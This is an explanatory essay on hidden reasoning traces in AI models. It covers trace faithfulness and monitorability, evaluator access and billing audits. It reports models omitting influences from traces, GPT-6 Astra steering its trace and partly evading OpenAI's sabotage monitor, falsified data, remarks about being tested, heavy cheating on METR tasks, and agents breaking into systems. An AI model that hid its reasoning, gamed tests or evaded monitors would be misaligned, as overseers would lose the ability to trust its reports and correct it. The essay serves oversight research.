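The OpenAI and Anthropic results are compatible because the tasks were so different. Using a hint in a quiz takes almost no thought, so the model can leave it out of the trace and still answer, but tampering with a program's tests usually takes some planning. Anthropic similarly noted that its questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning, and that a model might be unable to hide its real reasoning on harder ones. A trace is therefore better evidence about a complicated scheme than about a simple bias, and a trace with no sign of misbehavior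 doesn't show that the model behaved well.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that even a faithful reasoning trace, one that reflects what drove the answer, can fail to help a monitor when the task is too hard for the monitor to judge. In its security test, a panel of language models had trouble even when given the reference answer. The paper therefore recommends that anyone who reports monitorability specify which monitor they used and what it failed to catch.

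Faithfulness and monitorability can also change separately. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examined models trained to write shorter, cheaper traces. After this training, a model's trace was usually a worse guide to its answers on related questions, but it revealed outside influences about as often as before. Some methods shortened traces by 40 to 65% with no loss of faithfulness.

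### Astra's control over its own reasoning

A monitor is easier to trust if the model can't control what its reasoning trace looks like. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests in which 13 models received ordinary problems along with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to write only in lowercase or avoid a certain word. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Many noted in the trace that they were failing but still didn't comply. According to *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the conference paper on this work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions such as reasoning about genetics without using the word "chromosome".

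GPT-6 Astra is much better than earlier models at following instructions about what to write in its reasoning traces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models on traces of similar length, because long traces are harder to control. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. Astra wrote in its trace about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer.

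Astra evidently didn't need to write any reasoning to answer that question. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so it may still have to write down real steps for hard tasks. But Astra can do much more without writing any reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may have become about ten times longer.

OpenAI also measured how well a monitor could detect aspects of Astra's behavior, such as whether it had relied on a hint or exploited a flaw in a test. The score depends on how many real cases the monitor catches and how many innocent ones it clears, so a monitor that flags everything gets no credit. The monitor usually did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol when it could read only the trace, mainly because Astra's traces were shorter and sometimes almost empty. The gap narrowed for longer traces. On some health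 questions, though, even a long trace gave a seemingly independent reason for an answer that the patient's opinion had influenced.

When the monitor could read only the actions, it did better on Astra. Some of this improvement was real, since Astra's final answers more often cited what had influenced them. But some of it came from a test in which both models smuggled out confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skillfully.

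OpenAI released Astra anyway because the model was less likely to break security and safety rules in its other tests. OpenAI says it doesn't know why Astra has so much control over its reasoning, and that it is fairly confident it did not significantly train on the content of the traces. These results are more credible because OpenAI had little to gain commercially from publishing them, but only people with access to the original traces can check them.

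When reasoning traces are less informative, customers lose less if a provider hides them. But outsiders also have more reason to test the provider's monitoring, because OpenAI still relies partly on these traces to detect misbehavior.

### Who can read the original

Providers can still read the reasoning they hide from customers. OpenAI runs automated monitors on all internal and customer Astra traffic that involves tools, and these monitors read the full reasoning along with the actions. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a copy of OpenAI's systems and conceal it, a specialized monitor with the full record caught almost all of the sabotage. Astra was more successful against the monitoring system OpenAI has in regular use, sometimes avoiding the highest-priority alert, which pages the security team.

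Customers benefit from this monitoring, but they have to rely on OpenAI to notice a problem and tell them about it. A few outside organizations have seen original traces, on terms the companies set. METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has had the most access of those in this table. Apollo Research is a private organization that tests models for deception.

| Evaluator | Model | Access to reasoning |
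|---|---|---|
| METR | GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | Reasoning traces |
| METR | The most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (early 2026) | Raw traces |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol | Raw traces through the API |
| AISI | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | No full access |
| AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra | Raw traces |
| Apollo Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
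| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | Visible traces for two of three days |

Because of these gaps, AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its study of how models reason about cheating. Apollo had never seen GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning traces, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

Apollo's test of Astra shows why an evaluator would want the full reasoning traces. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across Apollo's tests, however, Astra's traces often included remarks about possibly being tested, in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way. A summary that left out these passing remarks would have made the results look much more reassuring.

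METR (2026) could not reliably estimate the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. A result like this depends on detecting the cheating, and reasoning traces have helped with that. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credits an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning with finding many cases of cheating and helping to establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

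But the companies keep a good deal of control over these evaluations. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement for the GPT-5.6 Sol test, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR's Sato says its GPT-5 report omitted some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, but that the redactions didn't affect the conclusions. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and did not independently verify this.

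METR had more freedom with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, since none of the four participating companies could veto publication. But each could redact its own nonpublic information, and could withdraw silently before approving any of it for release. An evaluator that may need access again also has some reason to be tactful, and METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

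Evaluators don't need anyone's permission to test open-weight models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations done without company involvement, all of models from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen. The evaluations it lists of American models were all partnerships.

Hidden traces also make published experiments harder to repeat. Outsiders could have repeated Anthropic's hint test when Anthropic ran it, because R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both displayed their reasoning. With a current Claude model, they would see only a summary of the reasoning. If the summary doesn't mention the hint, either the model or the summarizer may have left it out.

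### What developers complain about

When Google replaced Gemini's visible reasoning with summaries in May 2025, developers protested on the company's forum. Some said they could no longer see why a prompt had failed and had to guess at fixes. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, replied that the change was cosmetic and didn't affect the model's performance. He said few users of the Gemini app read the reasoning, and that summaries were a first step toward giving developers access to reasoning through the API. He agreed that some uses required the raw text and said Google could explore restoring it in its developer tool.

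Kilpatrick's point about app users may be right, but the people complaining were developers, who had read the traces because their products depended on them. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, makes the same complaint about agents. O'Shei accepts that traces aren't always reliable, but says they are often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. A developer who sees that sign early may be able to stop the agent before it destroys something.

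OpenAI's monitoring of customer traffic partly addresses this complaint, because its monitors can read the reasoning that is hidden from the developer. But the monitors check for misaligned behavior, and many costly mistakes don't involve any. An agent that uses February's exchange rate for a March invoice hasn't disobeyed anyone, so a misalignment monitor isn't meant to flag it. Only the customer is likely to know that the rate matters.

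Providers can also argue that showing raw reasoning is risky, because it may repeat private information, help an attacker get around safeguards, or mislead a reader who takes it for a finished explanation. These are good reasons to hide some traces from some readers, such as customers using a shop's chatbot, but weaker reasons to hide a trace from the business that supplied the private information and wants to investigate its own agent.

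### Paying for tokens that nobody else can count

Customers pay for hidden reasoning as well as for the answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's and Google's documentation on this point. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token answer, and both cost the same per token, 94% of the output charge is for text the customer never sees. The provider reports the token count, and the customer has no direct way to check it.

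*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes two ways a provider could exploit hidden reasoning. It could report tokens that the model never produced, or pad the reasoning with text that doesn't improve the answer. An accurate token count would expose only the first practice. A provider could still pad reasoning that customers can see, but they would be more likely to notice.

Researchers have proposed several audits. In *CoIn* (2025), the provider divides the hidden trace into blocks and gives a trusted auditor a cryptographic commitment to them, so the provider can't change the blocks later. The auditor then checks whether a sample of the blocks is relevant to the answer. *CoIn* reports detecting up to 94.7% of inflated token counts. *Predictive Auditing* describes PALACE, a method that uses the question and answer to estimate how much reasoning the task should have taken, and flags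 bills that differ too much from the estimate.

A third method, in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), works when the text is visible but the count is still uncertain, because software can divide the same sentence into tokens in more than one way. For each reply, the auditor subtracts the number of tokens the model would use on average for that text from the number the provider reports. Call the difference $E_i$. The auditor then updates a running score that starts at $M_0=1$:

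$$M_i = M_{i-1}(1+\lambda_i E_i)$$

Here $\lambda_i$ sets how strongly each reply affects the score, and the auditor keeps it small enough for the score to stay positive. If the provider is honest, the differences average zero and the score does not tend to rise. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however many replies the auditor checks. If the provider adds an average of five tokens per reply and $\lambda$ is 0.01, the score grows by about 5% with each reply and reaches 20 after roughly 60 replies.

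*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a dishonest provider could fool all three audits. In simulations, the provider could raise the reported token count by an average of 1,469% under *CoIn*, which would turn a $100 reasoning bill into about $1,569. PALACE allowed a 247% increase when the provider supplied the auditor's training data. The statistical method allowed a 50.85% increase even with the whole trace visible.

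These results show that an audit is weak when the provider supplies the evidence, but they don't show that any provider overcharges. *CoIn*, for example, can establish that a block of text is relevant to an answer, but not that the model wrote it while working on that answer. Hoque and colleagues recommend evidence outside the provider's control, such as hardware that certifies which program ran, cryptographic proof of the computation, or a third party that reruns the model.

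In the meantime, customers can compare the total price of a finished job across providers. A company that pays $4 for a task one month and $12 the next can switch, whether the increase came from false counts, padding or a model that reasons for too long. Competition therefore protects customers better against consistently high bills than against occasional false ones. It also works less well for customers whose agents would lose their hidden reasoning if they switched.

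### How much each remedy would leak

A remedy that gives outsiders more information may also give copiers more to train on. The possible leaks vary a great deal.

| Remedy | Who benefits most | What a copier might get |
|---|---|---|
| Raw traces for vetted evaluators | Evaluators, and the public through their reports | Nothing unless the evaluator's files leak |
| A few traces per customer on request | Developers | Many traces, if the copier has many accounts |
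| A published random sample | Researchers | A small training set |
| Delayed publication | Researchers | Reasoning from an older model |
| Tests of summary accuracy | Everyone who relies on summaries | Almost nothing |
| Audited token counts | Paying customers | Almost nothing, if the auditor sees no traces |
| Examination by the EU | Regulators | Nothing unless officials' or experts' files leak |

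Leaks from a vetted evaluator are unlikely but could be large. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 170 tasks with a limit of 32 million tokens per attempt. One attempt at each could use at most 5.4 billion tokens, more than the 4.3 billion in the dataset DeepSeek used to train R1's student models, though the real total would be far smaller because many tasks are short. An evaluator that tests several frontier models would still be an attractive target. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they use code names when they discuss it.

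Releasing traces to customers is riskier because copiers can open customer accounts too. If every account could unlock five traces a month to investigate mistakes, an honest developer might find that barely enough, but a copier with 25,000 accounts, about as many as Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June, could collect 125,000 a month. A provider could limit the offer to businesses whose identity it has checked, but that would exclude small developers and anonymous testers.

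Publishing a random sample limits how many traces are released, but the provider has to choose the sample size carefully. If a certain kind of bad reasoning appears in 1% of traces, a sample of 50 has only a 39% chance of including an example, while a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Three hundred is well below the thousand traces that Muennighoff and colleagues used for s1, and the s1 student learned much less from random traces than from selected ones. A sample of a few hundred therefore seems a reasonable compromise for common problems, though it would miss rare ones. The provider should generate the traces from test questions, because traces from real conversations could expose customers' data.

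Delaying the publication of reasoning traces reduces their commercial value, since a copier gains little from a model that free ones have already overtaken, but it may not reduce the danger as quickly. OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability as "Critical", its highest level, so publishing Astra's security traces after a year would be safe only if open models could do the same things by then. Researchers could use the delayed traces to repeat old experiments, but the traces would come too late for anyone deciding whether to use the current model.

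A provider could start testing the accuracy of its summaries immediately, and it would need to publish only percentages, which give copiers very little. An evaluator with access to the original traces could repeat Anthropic's hint test and record how often the traces and the summaries mention the hint. If traces mention it 25% of the time and the summarizer keeps four mentions in five (an invented figure), readers learn of the hint in 20% of cases. Similar tests could measure how often summaries preserve doubts, failed attempts and signs that the model knew it was in a test. The scores wouldn't explain any particular failure, but developers could use them to judge how far to trust a summary.

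How much a billing audit exposes depends on its design. Hardware can certify a token count without revealing any reasoning. *CoIn* gives an auditor some information about the reasoning trace. A third party that reruns the model needs the model itself, which is far more valuable to a thief than its traces.

### What regulators and courts can demand

All the arrangements described so far depend on the provider's consent, but the European Union can compel access in some cases. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider. If those aren't enough to judge whether the provider complies, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate serious risks across the EU.

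The law allows the Commission to request access through an API or other "appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It doesn't mention reasoning traces, so a provider might contest access to them, but wording that covers source code seems broad enough to include them. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials have to keep trade secrets confidential, which limits what copiers can learn but also means the public may see only the officials' conclusions. These powers concern compliance and large-scale risks, so they won't help a customer who disputes a bill or wants to know why an agent deleted some records.

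*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI must not become harder to scrutinize as it becomes more capable. It opens with OpenAI's internal agents, which spent several days breaking into systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI. No customer was running the agents, so investigators had to depend on OpenAI for any record of the agents' reasoning.

In a dispute over an accident involving a customer's AI agent, the customer's files may contain evidence in encrypted reasoning blocks that the customer can't read. A court could order the provider to decrypt the blocks from the time of the accident for an independent expert to examine and report on. This wouldn't help anyone distill the model, because only the expert would read the few traces involved, under a confidentiality order. But it works only if the customer saved the blocks and the provider still has the key.
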